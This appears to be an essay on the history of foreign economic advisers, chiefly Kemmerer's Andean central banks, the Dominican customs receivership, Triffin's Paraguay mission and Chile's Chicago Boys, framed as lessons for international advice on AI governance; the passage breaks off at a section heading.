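# Lessons from Foreign Economic Advisers for International Advice on AI Governance

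## How foreign advice to governments works

For more than a century, governments short of money or expertise have brought in foreigners to redesign their currencies, banks, budgets and industries. An advisory mission is a person or team from abroad that recommends, drafts or helps carry out a government's policy. The best-known missions dealt with money. In the first half of the twentieth century, a small circle of economists and bankers, who became known as money doctors, travelled from country to country setting up central banks, tying currencies to gold and putting budgets in order.

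The article *Money doctors and Latin American central banks* defines money doctors as agents who give expert economic advice to foreign governments. Álvarez, Bignon and colleagues, in *Money Doctors Around the Globe* (2024), find the usual definition too narrow. They would include anyone who diagnoses and treats a monetary problem, even a country's own bankers and ministers. Their definition suits a history of monetary reform, but it suits a study of advisory missions less well, because governments often wanted an adviser who was foreign.

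Edwin Kemmerer, a Princeton economist and the most famous of the money doctors, compared two kinds of advisers to two kinds of doctors in *Praca ekonomicznego doradcy rządów*, the Polish text of a speech he gave to the American Economic Association in December 1926. Some advisers are like a family doctor, who prescribes a treatment and sees the patient through to recovery. They take on administrative duties and stay for years, as Jeremiah Smith did in Hungary. Others are like a consulting specialist. They diagnose the problem, recommend a remedy and leave after three to six months, and the locals carry it out. The choice affects who takes the blame, because a specialist has usually left before anyone knows whether the remedy worked.

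### What sets an advisory mission apart

A government that takes foreign advice keeps the right to refuse it, at least in law, whereas a colonial power makes the decisions itself and the people it rules cannot dismiss it.

Under conditionality, a lender makes a loan, aid or access depend on following certain advice, so a borrower may follow advice it thinks foolish to get the money. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has long lent on such terms. Sometimes the condition is that the borrower ask for advice. In *The Money Doctors* (1997), the Latin America scholar Paul Drake recounts how President George Bush told Boris Yeltsin in 1991 that Russia could get no massive new loans until it sought the IMF's guidance.

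An advisory mission has a broader role than an ordinary consultancy. It helps decide what the policy should be, and who leads it may matter a good deal to foreign banks and governments. A consulting firm that audits a tax office answers a question the ministry has already framed, and few people outside the ministry care which firm it was.

These distinctions are harder to apply to historical cases than to define. *Financial Missionaries to the World* (Rosenberg 2004) shows that in the early twentieth century, private American banks made loans partly to pressure foreign governments into accepting American advisers. A government in that position had invited its adviser, but in a sense it had done so in exchange for a loan.

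### Where an adviser's authority comes from

In the early twentieth century, an American financial adviser's authority could come from colonial rule, a treaty, a loan contract or a professional engagement.

After the war with Spain in 1898, the United States sent economists along with troops to the territories it had taken. Kemmerer began his career as one of these economists, in the Philippines from 1903 to 1906. Under a treaty, a country stayed sovereign but signed over one function of the state, usually the collection of customs duties. A loan contract with private bankers could do something similar. In 1922 Bolivia borrowed $33 million on terms that placed much of its revenue under an American-run Permanent Fiscal Commission. An adviser on a professional engagement had a fee and a reputation but could not compel anybody to act.

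Drake argues that the advice changed much less than its legal basis. Missions independent of Washington and Wall Street used persuasion in South America to obtain much of what American officials had obtained by force in the Caribbean: stable exchange rates, efficient customs houses, and reliable debt service. He adds that the State Department knew governments would accept the same advice more readily from a private economist than from an American official.

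### The Dominican customs receivership

The Dominican Republic shows how authority by treaty worked in practice. By 1904 the country was in its fifth year of civil war and could not pay its debts. According to *Fiscal Receiverships and Charter Cities* (Arroyo and Maurer, 2013), President Carlos Morales had to plead with a reluctant United States government before it agreed to run his country's customs houses. The United States Senate would not approve a first agreement in 1905, so the two governments went ahead without a treaty. George Colton, a retired American colonel, took over the customs service on 31 March. The Senate ratified a new text on 25 February 1907 (*The Convention of 1907 Between the United States and the Dominican Republic*), and the treaty took effect that August (receiver's report to the State Department, 1907).

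The *Convention between the United States of America and the Dominican Republic* (1907) rested on a plan to settle creditors' claims, which had a face value of more than $30 million, for no more than about $17 million. The Dominican government would raise the cash by selling $20 million of new bonds at five per cent interest. The plan depended on the United States collecting Dominican customs revenue.

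The President of the United States appointed a General Receiver, who collected all Dominican customs duties until the last bond was paid off. The receiver first covered his own expenses, which could not exceed five per cent of collections unless both governments agreed. On the first day of each month he paid $100,000 to the bankers' agent for the loan. These payments totalled $1.2 million a year, exactly the interest on $20 million of bonds plus the required one per cent repayment of principal. The rest went to the Dominican government, or to buying back bonds if the government chose. If revenue exceeded $3 million in a year, half of the excess had to go towards paying off the debt.

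Two further clauses went well beyond collection. The republic could not increase its public debt without American agreement. It could change its import duties only if the American president accepted that the new rates, applied to the trade of the previous two years, would have raised more than $2 million in each year.

Dominican politicians tried to limit the convention they were signing. Their Congress approved it in May 1907 by a two-thirds vote and attached "explanations", which appear in the State Department's *The Dominican Minister to the Secretary of State* (1907). Under these, the American president's power of appointment would not cover customs employees whom the Dominican executive appointed under Dominican law, and the United States would protect the receiver only if the Dominican government could not. The State Department replied that it agreed, and then restated its own reading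 of the power to appoint.

In June 1907 the Dominican Congress passed a law under which importers paid the receiver directly, but according to schedules drawn up by Dominican officers called interventores. An American official in Santo Domingo pointed out to the State Department (1907) that whoever classifies and values the goods in effect decides the duty. Independent interventores, he wrote, "might not always be of assistance to the receivership". In 1914 the State Department extended American involvement from collecting duties to preparing the Dominican budget, without amending the article it relied on. It used the clause on customs employees to install an expert who would help prepare the budget, at a salary of $8,000 and outside the receiver's control.

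### Why governments ask for outsiders

The most obvious reason governments hire foreign advisers is that they lack expertise at home. Kemmerer told his audience that most of the countries he had worked in were young economies where the study of economics had hardly developed, so a government had far more people to choose from if it looked abroad. But he based his case on the foreigner's independence rather than on superior skill. A foreigner, he said, has no party, probably no investments in the country, and no cousins pressing schemes on him. The same recommendation would carry much less weight coming from a local economist.

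Governments hoped to buy this kind of neutral advice, and Drake agrees that many Latin Americans saw foreign technocrats as standing above local factions. Kemmerer's career gave him an interest in thinking so. He was also candid about another motive for hiring foreign advisers, which is hard to reconcile with neutrality. A country that let Americans reorganise its finances improved its chances of getting an American loan, and on better terms. Drake calls the advisers' endorsement a seal of approval for risky borrowers. An adviser who is valuable because lenders trust him may well be neutral between a country's landowners and its bankers, but it is harder to believe that he is neutral between the country and its creditors.

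Inviting foreign advisers could also be a way to win over another government, not just lenders. Young officers seized power in Ecuador in 1925, and the United States withdrew recognition. Arroyo and Maurer describe how the junta invited an American mission, hoping to regain recognition, and how the government later put an American, William Roddy, in charge of customs. The United States recognized the government in August 1928. The following year, a new constitution stripped Roddy of his authority, though he stayed on as an adviser.

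Governments also use foreign experts to deflect blame. Drake writes that new leaders have used mission reports to blame their predecessors for mismanagement, and that governments have pointed to the experts when asking citizens for sacrifices. During the depression of the 1930s, some governments used the experts as an excuse for suspending payments to foreign creditors.

### Four questions to ask of any mission

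To understand a case of foreign advice, we need to know what conflicts of interest the advisers had, who in the country they advised accepted the advice, whom the advisers answered to, and what followed. Peru's experience in the 1920s shows why we should consider conflicts of interest and domestic acceptance separately.

A conflict of interest is a financial, career or national stake that could bias an adviser's judgement, whether or not it does. In 1921 President Augusto Leguía asked the US government to choose an American to run Peru's customs. Arroyo and Maurer report that the Secretary of State agreed after hearing from Standard Oil of New Jersey, which wanted Peru to raise more revenue from sources other than oil taxes. The economist he nominated, William Cumberland, may have been entirely honest, but the people who sent him had a stake in his work.

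Acceptance at home has two parts, local legitimacy and ownership. Local legitimacy means that the people and institutions who must live with the result accept the advice and the adviser as rightful. Ownership is a government's commitment to a policy, which it shows by choosing, changing and defending that policy. President Leguía was eager to have Cumberland's help, and offered him $16,000 a year, a weekly meeting and a seat on the board of the central bank. But the customs officials whose work was to change did not share the president's enthusiasm. They routinely disobeyed Cumberland's orders, and he met threats of violence when he insisted.

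Accountability concerns who can demand reasons from an adviser, and who can impose a penalty or obtain a remedy. The Dominican receiver sent monthly accounts to both governments, and officials of either could examine them, so both could demand reasons. But the American president appointed him, and no clause let the Dominican government dismiss him. Importers who disputed an assessment could appeal to a Dominican tariff court. In the first twenty months, under the interim arrangement, the court decided thirty-six cases and ruled against the American administration once. That record could reflect careful assessments or a timid court.

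### Why results are hard to credit to advice

Researchers can fairly easily establish whether a government adopted an adviser's proposals. Kemmerer said that governments had put most of his into practice, apart from those on taxation, which met strong resistance. It is much harder to establish whether the country did better as a result. Governments call advisers when they are already in trouble, so a simple comparison with countries that called nobody will make advisers look harmful. Comparing a country before and after the advice can instead make advisers look more effective than they were, since some crises ease on their own. Nor can anyone observe what the same government would have done alone. Drake notes that money doctors succeeded most when they polished and legitimised proposals that ruling elites already favoured. In such cases reform might have come anyway, later or in a rougher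 form.

The Dominican receivership looked like a success at first, and revenue rose. The Americans found the 150-mile Haitian border unpatrolled and organised a mounted guard of 118 Dominicans under five American commanders. They also bought four armed cutters to catch smugglers at sea and had samples of every cargo sent to a central office for checking. But during the civil war, insurgents had raised money by seizing customs houses, and those raids stopped once Americans were in the buildings and gunboats patrolled offshore. Arroyo and Maurer conclude that nobody can say how much of the gain came from better management and how much from deterrence. The receivership also failed to secure the lasting stability its supporters expected. American marines occupied the country in 1916 and stayed until 1924.

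The same study finds that, across the American receiverships of 1904 to 1934, revenue fell after the foreigners took over. Arroyo and Maurer tried to rule out the possibility that falling revenue had brought the receivers in. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on outside influences which made a receivership more likely but did not affect revenue in any other way. The result held. They attribute the fall to foreign officials disrupting the informal arrangements by which the customs services had worked and putting nothing effective in their place.

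Mitchener and Weidenmier use a different measure in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* and reach a more favorable conclusion. They find that defaulting countries that gave up control of their finances for an extended period could afterwards issue large amounts of new debt. Both findings can be true, because a receiver who pays the bondholders before the government makes a country a safer borrower even if he collects less in total. But new borrowing was not necessarily good for the country. Rosenberg records that by the mid-1920s even early supporters of the policy feared it was encouraging the excessive debt that leads to default. *Public Goods and Bads* argues that research on the Roosevelt Corollary, Theodore Roosevelt's claim of a right to intervene in troubled Latin American states, has counted the economic benefits and neglected harms such as the precedent it set for later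 military interventions.

Better comparisons help somewhat in judging an adviser's effect. Álvarez and colleagues want historians to study countries that reformed their monetary systems without foreign help, and documents from before a mission arrived can show what local officials already intended. Neither can establish what would have happened in the same country without the adviser.

### The equivalents in AI

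Governments now also seek outside help with artificial intelligence. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Several have dropped "safety" from their names, and some work together in an international network. An AI safety adviser is an expert who advises a government on preventing harm from AI, especially from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI capacity-building programme provides training, tools and institutions meant to let a country do this work without outside advisers.

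## American advice on Latin American central banks, 1923–1945

Bolivians protested against the American-run fiscal commission that came with their country's 1922 loan, because the people supervising their taxes answered to the creditors whom those taxes would repay. Andean governments still wanted loans from New York, but without such a commission. They preferred to hire an American themselves for a few months, someone bankers would trust.

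Kemmerer fitted that description. Between 1923 and 1931 he led missions to Colombia, Chile, Ecuador, Bolivia and Peru, and designed a central bank for each. Time's *Doctor's Dilemma* counted 13 national "patients" on five continents by 1934. It quoted an editor who called him "the wisest financier in the world".

Kemmerer's 1923 mission to Colombia included Howard Jefferson of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, an economist and a language scholar from Yale, and the accountant Thomas Lill. The missions were private engagements, but *American Reformers Abroad* (Seidel, 1972) documents their close ties to Washington and to American lenders. When Kemmerer was invited to Peru in 1920, he first asked the State Department whether it would approve. The Commerce Department's foreign trade bureau valued Lill's work in Colombia so highly that it tried, without success, to place him in similar posts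 in Argentina, Chile and Peru. William Renwick, the customs expert on the 1925 Chilean mission, represented the trustees of an American loan to El Salvador. Governments that hired Kemmerer could choose their own adviser, but they were choosing from a small circle of people who also had ties to lenders and the US government.

### One design for five countries

*The Money Doctor in the Andes* (Drake 1988) shows that Kemmerer recommended the same monetary, fiscal and banking reforms in all five countries. He advised each country to adopt a currency with a fixed value in gold, a central bank to defend that value, a banking law with a superintendent to enforce it, and new rules for the national budget. He added proposals on other subjects, even the penal code, where local conditions seemed to call for them.

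Kemmerer favoured a gold-exchange standard, under which a central bank could hold part of its reserves in dollars or pounds, which could be exchanged for gold, instead of in metal. Only the central bank could issue banknotes. It had to keep reserves worth at least half of its notes and deposits, or 60 per cent in Colombia. It could lend to commercial banks by rediscounting, that is, buying short-term bills that those banks had already bought from their customers. The law also capped its lending to the government at a fraction of its capital that never exceeded 30 per cent. Kemmerer had strongly criticised the region's older note-issuing banks for lending too much to governments.

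The boards of directors were meant to keep any one group from taking over. *Money doctors and Latin American central banks*, by the economic historian Juan Flores Zendejas, sets out who chose the directors:

| Country | Central bank dates from | Minimum reserve | Directors chosen by government | Directors chosen by banks | Directors chosen by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | July 1923 | 60% | 3 | 6 | 0 |
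| Chile | August 1925 | 50% | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Ecuador | March 1927 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Bolivia | July 1928 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Peru | April 1931 | 50% | 3 | 3 | 4–5 |

In Chile the trade unions chose a director, which was new. Kemmerer argued that this director could explain the bank to workers and the workers' views to the bank. Ecuador's unions also had a seat, but those in Colombia, Bolivia and Peru did not. Kemmerer said that no single interest had a majority on Chile's board. In Colombia, the banks appointed a majority of the directors, choosing the three for agriculture and industry as well as three of their own. Colombia dropped that arrangement in 1930 after much criticism.

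### How the reforms became law

Drake finds that legislatures adopted all of Kemmerer's main proposals with almost no debate. In some countries, that is weak evidence that people widely agreed with them, because nobody could have debated them.

President Arturo Alessandri of Chile had invited Kemmerer in 1922, and the Chilean parliament was still arguing over monetary reform when the military ousted Alessandri in 1924. Some politicians wanted a central bank bound by strict gold rules, and others feared such rules would be too rigid. The new rulers ended the argument by legislating without parliament. A decree-law of 21 August 1925 created Chile's central bank. Laws on the currency, commercial banks, the budget and the railways passed in the same period.

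Bolivia had a legislature, but an American diplomat in La Paz reported in early 1928 that President Hernando Siles was a dictator in all but name and had stifled opposition. In Ecuador, the government that took power after the 1925 coup was based in Quito, in the highlands, and its chief opponents were the bankers of Guayaquil, on the coast. A central bank in Quito would end those bankers' power to issue money. Ecuador had set up a central office to issue notes before Kemmerer arrived, so the government clearly already wanted this reform.

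Even so, the reforms had support outside government. Inflation had provoked protests in Chile, where unions expected a central bank to protect the value of wages. The main parties in Colombia's parliament welcomed Kemmerer's plan despite criticism from nationalists. A Bolivian newspaper called him "the magician of world finances".

Most of the opponents had money at stake. A mine owner who sold tin for pounds and paid wages in bolivianos gained whenever the boliviano fell, so a fixed exchange rate would cost him. Private banks in Bolivia and Colombia profited well from issuing their own notes and did not want to stop.

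Supporters of the reforms wanted different things, some of them incompatible. Farmers and manufacturers expected the new central banks to give them long-term loans at low interest. Kemmerer had always opposed this. He thought central banks should make only short-term loans and leave other lending to mortgage banks and commercial banks. After 1927 Ecuador's central bank tightened credit sharply even though it held far more reserves than the law required. Colombian farmers, who had backed the reform, felt shut out of credit. In several countries the coalition behind Kemmerer was breaking up before the Depression began.

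### Bond prices and the secret retainer

Investors trusted Kemmerer's endorsement, so news of a Kemmerer mission tended to raise the price of a country's bonds in New York. The higher price allowed the government to sell its next bonds at a lower rate of interest, because it reduced the yield that buyers could get on the old ones. A bond that pays $8 a year yields 10 per cent to a buyer who pays $80 for it, but about 8.9 per cent to one who pays $90.

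Governments did get loans, by selling bonds in New York and London. They built public works with the money, and their currencies held steady. Some of the money also went into the central banks' reserves. This made the banks look stronger than they were, since they could not count on replacing borrowed reserves if foreigners stopped lending. Peru shows how much governments cared about the loans. Its first reserve bank, founded in 1922, followed the ideas of William Cumberland, the American customs administrator and a former student of Kemmerer's. Cumberland resigned from the bank's board in 1924 because no foreign loans could be arranged.

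From 1924 to 1929 the New York investment bank Dillon, Read, one of the lenders, secretly paid Kemmerer a retainer of $3,000 a year. His missions to Chile, Ecuador and Bolivia all fell within that period. The agreement suspended the retainer while he was on a mission and for sixty days afterwards, so no bank was paying him while he advised a government. But he stayed in contact with the bankers and knew that the payments would resume.

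Dillon, Read lent Bolivia $14 million in February 1927, and Kemmerer's mission submitted its main reports that June. In September 1928, long after the sixty days had run out, the bank completed a second loan, of $23 million. According to Seidel, Bolivia received only $18.88 million of this, about 82 cents for each dollar it had promised to repay. The Commerce Department had objected to the loan on economic grounds but said it would give way if the State Department had overriding political reasons for it.

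The retainer probably did not change the reforms Kemmerer recommended, because he had proposed much the same package to Colombia in 1923, before Dillon, Read began paying him. It could more easily have affected his view of how much a country could safely borrow, and from whom. The sum was modest next to the $16,000 a year that Peru had offered Cumberland, and it may have had no effect. But Kemmerer's clients had no chance to judge that. A finance minister who knew about the retainer could have sought a second opinion on the loans.

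### What gold required of a central bank after 1929

At the end of the 1920s, foreign lending largely stopped and export prices collapsed. Investors began exchanging their pesos and sucres for gold or dollars and moving the money abroad. Kemmerer's rules left the central banks little choice about how to respond.

Suppose a central bank has 100 million pesos of notes and deposits outstanding and holds gold worth 50 million, exactly the legal minimum of 50 per cent. Investors exchange 10 million pesos for gold. The bank now has 90 million pesos outstanding and 40 million in gold, a reserve of 44 per cent. It cannot easily get more gold, because exports are earning less and nobody abroad will lend. To get back to 50 per cent, it calls in 10 million pesos of loans to commercial banks, which cuts its notes and deposits to 80 million. The loss of 10 million in gold has reduced the money supply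 by 20 million.

Commercial banks that must repay the central bank then call in loans from farms and factories, which sell inventory and lay off workers to raise cash. Prices fall, existing debts become harder to repay, and nervous depositors withdraw more money.

Most central banks started with some reserves above the minimum, so they did not have to cut at once. They first raised their discount rate, the interest they charged commercial banks, hoping to persuade people to keep their money in the country. Chile's central bank did this in early 1931 and also rationed its lending to banks, knowing this would hurt them. Its directors recorded their regret that they had no other tool for slowing the loss of gold.

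In December 1931 representatives of the central banks met in Lima. Bolivia's central bank had called the conference after Britain left the gold standard that autumn. In a memorandum to the others, it warned that strict gold standard rules could cause violent deflation and social turmoil in a country whose foreign payments were out of balance. The delegates nonetheless declared that they were willing to stay on gold. A British observer reported to London that the bankers really wanted more loans from New York.

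### Countries with and without Kemmerer's banks

Flores Zendejas compares the countries that Kemmerer advised with others in the region, including Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay, which had no central bank in the 1920s. The countries without a central bank left the gold standard first, while their reserves were still fairly high, and Kemmerer's clients left last. Flores Zendejas concludes that these clients were the most committed to the orthodox policies of the 1920s, and that low reserves were not the main reason governments gave up gold. Many did so because they urgently needed to provide credit.

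The comparison does not prove that Kemmerer caused the delay. Governments that invited him were already keen on gold and foreign loans, and might have stayed on gold without him. Domestic politics mattered too. In Argentina, President Hipólito Yrigoyen was politically weak and had good reason to avoid a recession. Still, Kemmerer had given his clients institutions whose main duty was to defend the currency's gold value, and directors who took that duty seriously.

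It is harder to say whether the delay made people poorer. The article also gives figures for output, exports and reserves. In this table, output and exports in 1929 are set at 100, and so are gold reserves in 1928:

| Country | Kemmerer central bank | Output, 1932 | Value of exports, 1932 | Gold reserves, 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Yes | 56 | 12 | 36 |
| Peru | Yes | 78 | 28 | 63 |
| Colombia | Yes | 104 | 77 | 21 |
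| Ecuador | Yes | 105 | 47 | 41 |
| Bolivia | Yes | no figure | 38 | 62 |
| Argentina | No | 86 | 63 | 53 |
| Brazil | No | 95 | 67 | 14 |
| Uruguay | No | 87 | 29 | 67 |

The countries Kemmerer advised had both the worst results and the best. Chile's output fell by almost half, but its exports had fallen by 88 per cent, which no monetary system could have offset. Peru, which had a Kemmerer bank, did worse than Uruguay, which lost a similar share of its exports. Colombia, which also had one, did better than Brazil, a roughly comparable country. With so few countries, and such different exports, the figures cannot show whether Kemmerer's banks helped.

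His endorsement did not protect the bondholders either. By the mid-1930s, all five countries had stopped paying their foreign bonds in full. Argentina, which had left the gold standard early and never adopted his plan, kept paying its national debt.

### How far Kemmerer was to blame

In Kemmerer's defense, nobody in 1925 was planning for a collapse on the scale of 1929. Inflation generally fell in the countries he visited. The Depression also hit countries that had never hired him, and those without a central bank had complained of scarce credit in the 1920s too. Otto Niemeyer of the Bank of England, a rival adviser, thought Kemmerer paid too little attention to "practical dangers or local administrative conditions", but accepted that the crisis was not a fair test of Kemmerer's results.

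A less generous judgement, made in an internal Bank of England report in 1933, is that a bank designed for countries living on one or two exports should have allowed for a bad year. Because these economies depended on a few primary products, the report argued, some movement in the exchange rate was normal and not necessarily a great worry. Kemmerer's system also required balanced budgets, which governments there had rarely managed.

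Historians disagree about whether Kemmerer changed his advice after the crisis began. Flores Zendejas argues in his article that money doctors did not revise their advice. But Flores Zendejas and Nodari (2021), in *Latin American Experiments in Central Banking*, find that Kemmerer favoured some measures to support the economy during the slump after 1929. Local officials resisted them for fear that investors would lose faith in the currency. At the time of the Lima conference, for example, he recommended that central banks buy and sell securities to regulate the amount of money. Guillermo Subercaseaux, who became governor of Chile's central bank in 1933, objected that this would not work in countries without a developed market in suitable short-term bills. Both accounts can be right if Kemmerer loosened his advice on how to run a central bank but still supported the gold standard. By then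 he had spent years teaching officials that credibility came first, so he bears some responsibility for their caution.

The central banks survived, and Drake counts this among the missions' lasting effects because the banks gave central governments new ways to manage the economy. But they survived largely by dropping Kemmerer's rules. Chile lowered its minimum gold reserve from 50 to 35 per cent and raised the limit on lending to the government from 20 to 80 per cent of the bank's capital and reserves. Chile's central bank complained that it had become "a bank of issue under Government control". Colombia and Ecuador took similar steps. In Peru, where Kemmerer delivered his plan in April 1931, the government ignored or reversed most of his proposals.

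The results were less bad than orthodox economists had feared. Flores Zendejas and Nodari find that expansionary policy coincided with recovery in the region, that inflation was slowing from about 1934, and that central banks generally did not become a permanent source of money for the treasury. When central banks did lend heavily to governments, it was usually because of war and political turmoil. Three of Kemmerer's five client countries fought wars in these years.

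Kemmerer himself suffered little for the failings of his system. Colombia invited him back in 1930, and Peru brought him in the following year, when those failings were already visible elsewhere. The closest he came to a penalty was in the United States in 1936, when President Franklin Roosevelt's administration dropped him from consideration as a governor of the Federal Reserve. A memorandum to the president criticized his loyalty to the old gold standard and said that throughout the Depression he had warned only against inflation, never against deflation.

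### Niemeyer's plan and Prebisch's bank in Argentina

British advisers took over some of Kemmerer's work in the 1930s. The Bank of England watched his central banks closely, and British officials wanted to preserve their country's trade and influence in South America. Governments found such advice much less attractive when no money came with it. Niemeyer went to Brazil in 1931 and recommended a central bank, but President Getúlio Vargas showed little interest once it became clear that no British loan would follow, and Brazil did not carry out the plan.

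Argentina called in Niemeyer too, and in 1933 he proposed a central bank much like Kemmerer's. It would mainly regulate credit to keep the peso at its legal value, and it would not supervise commercial banks. Members of the Argentine Congress objected that he had ignored how weak those banks were.

The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who had worked at the state-owned Banco de la Nación and served as undersecretary of finance, drew up a different plan. He wanted the central bank to cushion the Argentine economy against the swings in export earnings and foreign investment that regularly upset it. In good years the bank would restrict credit and build up gold and foreign currency. In bad years it would spend those reserves so that credit did not have to shrink when exports fell. It could also buy and sell securities, and it would supervise the commercial banks. The bank opened in 1935 and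 had to organise a rescue of commercial banks that same year.

Historians disagree about how much of the result was Niemeyer's. Richard Sayers, who wrote a history of the Bank of England, thought the Argentine bank was close to Niemeyer's recommendations, while Florencia Sember sees a profound difference. Both plans set a minimum reserve of 25 per cent and limited lending to the government to 10 per cent of tax revenue. They differed on the purpose of the bank, and Argentina followed Prebisch on that point. The government started from a foreign report and let its own experts rewrite the parts that did not suit the country, which is good evidence of ownership.

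Latin American economists were soon advising one another. Hermann Max, a critic of the gold standard at Chile's central bank, advised Costa Rica in 1936 and Venezuela for several years. Before founding its central bank in 1939, Venezuela sent its own mission to six countries. The mission's head rejected the Federal Reserve as a model and found Canada's economy more like Venezuela's.

### Robert Triffin in Paraguay

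American advice resumed in the 1940s, now from a Federal Reserve Board team led by Robert Triffin, a young Belgian-born economist. *Central bankers as good neighbours* (Helleiner, 2009) argues that these missions rejected both the content and the style of Kemmerer's. An earlier American mission, to Cuba in 1941 and 1942, had shown that technical quality was not enough. It recommended a central bank, but opposition from bankers in Cuba delayed the plan until 1948.

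Triffin's first important assignment was Paraguay. The work began in 1942, when the US government arranged for Paraguayan bankers to study in the United States. That December, Triffin wrote a programme of study for one Paraguayan official. Paraguay reformed its currency in 1943, replacing the peso with the guaraní. Triffin returned on a second mission in 1944 to work on the banking system.

Triffin differed most clearly from Kemmerer on what a central bank should do when money left the country. In the earlier example, the bank lost 10 million in gold and had to call in 10 million of loans. Triffin thought a central bank should instead be able to lend more at home to make up for the money that had gone. It would draw on reserves saved in good export years, as in Prebisch's plan. If the outflow continued, the authorities could restrict purchases of foreign currency so that essential imports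 came first. These measures protect an economy from a temporary fall in exports, but they can exhaust the reserves and feed inflation if the fall is permanent or the government simply wants to spend.

Kemmerer's team had proposed essentially the same laws in each country, but Triffin fitted his to Paraguay and drafted them with Paraguayan officials. He also consulted other Latin Americans, above all Prebisch, who had lost his post at the Argentine central bank in 1943. Prebisch, who had reworked a British adviser's plan ten years earlier, helped shape American advice by supporting the Federal Reserve's missions in 1945 and 1946 and writing papers for Paraguay and the Dominican Republic.

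These missions served American interests too. Roosevelt's Good Neighbor policy, which renounced armed intervention in Latin America, was meant to win friends in the region, which the United States needed during the war. The missions also helped American exporters. The US ambassador in Paraguay noted that the 1943 reform had made American goods much easier to import by sharply cutting the cost of sending payments abroad. Helleiner also points to the politics of the New Deal, Roosevelt's domestic economic reform programme. Triffin and his colleagues believed that governments should manage their economies, and they wanted other countries to be able to do the same.

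Nobody has suggested that Triffin received a retainer like Kemmerer's. He worked for a public body, and others inside the American system could question his work. Allan Sproul, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised concerns about his advice in 1945, and the Board drew up written criteria for handling foreign requests. But ordinary Paraguayans had no comparable way to challenge the reforms, because Higinio Morínigo ruled the country as a dictator. Triffin won over officials and experts, but it is much less clear what the public thought.

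Other governments were impressed and asked for their own missions. Guatemala founded a new central bank in 1946, after Triffin's work there. The Dominican Republic, where American receivers had once collected customs duties, followed in 1947.

Triffin's ideas had an easier start than Kemmerer's. Wartime demand for exports was increasing the region's reserves, so his institutions faced no crisis like that of 1929 in their first years. Paraguay then had a civil war in 1947, followed by years of rapid inflation, which its central bank, with wide powers to lend, did not prevent. The guaraní is still Paraguay's currency. Prebisch later led the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America, founded in 1948, where economists from the region developed policies for its own conditions.

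## The Chicago training programme for Chilean economists

Prebisch's commission was based in Santiago, and its ideas dominated Chilean economics in the 1950s and 1960s. Even some businessmen and right-wing politicians agreed that the state should protect local industry and steer its growth. American officials saw these ideas as Marxist. The Chilean journalist Daniel Matamala writes in ProMarket that the US ambassador at the time called the country's leading economics school, at the University of Chile, "a communist nest".

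Kemmerer had brought Chile draft laws in 1925. Under the Chicago programme, the Americans instead paid for young Chileans to study in the United States, hoping to change how the next generation of Chilean economists thought.

### The agreement between the two universities

Albion Patterson, who represented the US government's aid agency in Chile, sponsored the programme. He knew economists at the University of Chicago through an agricultural project in southern Chile, and in 1953 he began talks with Theodore Schultz, the head of Chicago's economics department. Inkstick's *Chile's Chicago Boys* reports that Schultz had received $875,000 in grants from the US government and wanted to test his theories in Chile. The Chilean partner was the Catholic University in Santiago, a stronghold of the conservative elite that, like the University of Chicago, was not accountable to Chilean voters.

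Accounts date the agreement to 1955 or 1956. American professors arrived in Santiago in March 1956, and the first Chilean students left for Chicago that September. José Piñera, who studied at the Catholic University and later became a minister, writes in *How Chile Was Saved* (2003) that the agreement ran for three years and the universities renewed it twice. The US aid agency and the Ford Foundation, an American charity, supported the programme, according to the Online Archive of California's *Inventory of the Chicago Boys and Latin American Market Reformers Collection*.

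Matamala counts 26 Chileans who studied at Chicago under the agreement between 1956 and 1964. The Chilean economist Leonidas Montes puts the number at almost a hundred in *Friedman's two visits to Chile in context*, probably because he includes later students. Only six Chileans had completed a doctorate there by 1973. Most came home with a master's degree, which Chicago regarded as a proper qualification for government work. Chileans came to call them the "Chicago Boys", a name that a student affairs officer at the Catholic University apparently coined.

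### What the students learned

Arnold Harberger, a specialist in public finance, was the professor closest to the Chileans. He was married to a Chilean, and the couple often had the students to their home. Milton Friedman, the department's most famous member, supervised only one of the six doctorates.

In Levy's *Interview with Arnold Harberger* (1999), Harberger said students learned that theory mattered, but only if it helped to explain the real world, and that market forces "really work". They also learned that a government that tried to overrule supply and demand would run into trouble. The professors used many practical examples to show these forces at work. Harberger denied that the teaching was ideological, and as evidence he said that no one used Friedman's popular book *Free to Choose* in class. The book came out in 1980, so this is weak evidence about the teaching in the 1950s and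 1960s.

A better guide is *The Department of Economics at the University of Chicago, 1947–1982* (Harberger and Edwards, 2021), a conversation between Harberger and Sebastian Edwards, a Chilean former student. Edwards, who arrived in 1977, remembered a "Fortress Chicago" whose students felt besieged by the rest of the profession and rather enjoyed it. Harberger replied that as many of his colleagues voted Democratic as Republican, and that nobody in the department doubted the importance of market forces. A Chilean student could therefore get excellent training in economics without a single professor who shared the views then dominant in Santiago.

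The training did not determine every graduate's views. Ricardo Ffrench-Davis, who received his doctorate from Chicago in 1971, became a prominent critic of the policies that his fellow graduates carried out.

### Seventeen years on the margins

The returning graduates first won control of the Catholic University's economics school. After that, the programme's ideas could spread without anyone being sent abroad. Piñera graduated from the school in 1970 and took his doctorate at Harvard, but he still considered himself a Chicago Boy.

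The group as a whole had no influence on the elected governments of Jorge Alessandri, a conservative, and his successor, Eduardo Frei, who governed from 1964 to 1970. Ffrench-Davis did hold a senior post at the central bank under Frei. The group found more support in business. Agustín Edwards, the owner of the newspaper *El Mercurio*, paid for a think tank where they could work.

Alessandri ran for president again in 1970, and his campaign asked a group of young economists, many of them Harberger's former students, for an economic programme. Harberger recalled that their programme was too free-market for Alessandri. The candidate's political advisers changed it so much that none of the economists wanted their names on it.

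Salvador Allende, a Marxist, won the election. The economists kept meeting and developed their rejected programme into a long plan for freeing the economy, later known as *El Ladrillo* ("The Brick"). Harberger thought it existed only as typescript and carbon copies when the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. Yet Montes cites a report that every leader of the armed forces had a copy on his desk the next day. Rolf Lüders, a Chicago Boy who later became finance minister, said that a programme of this kind was necessary for the coup.

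### From advisers to ministers

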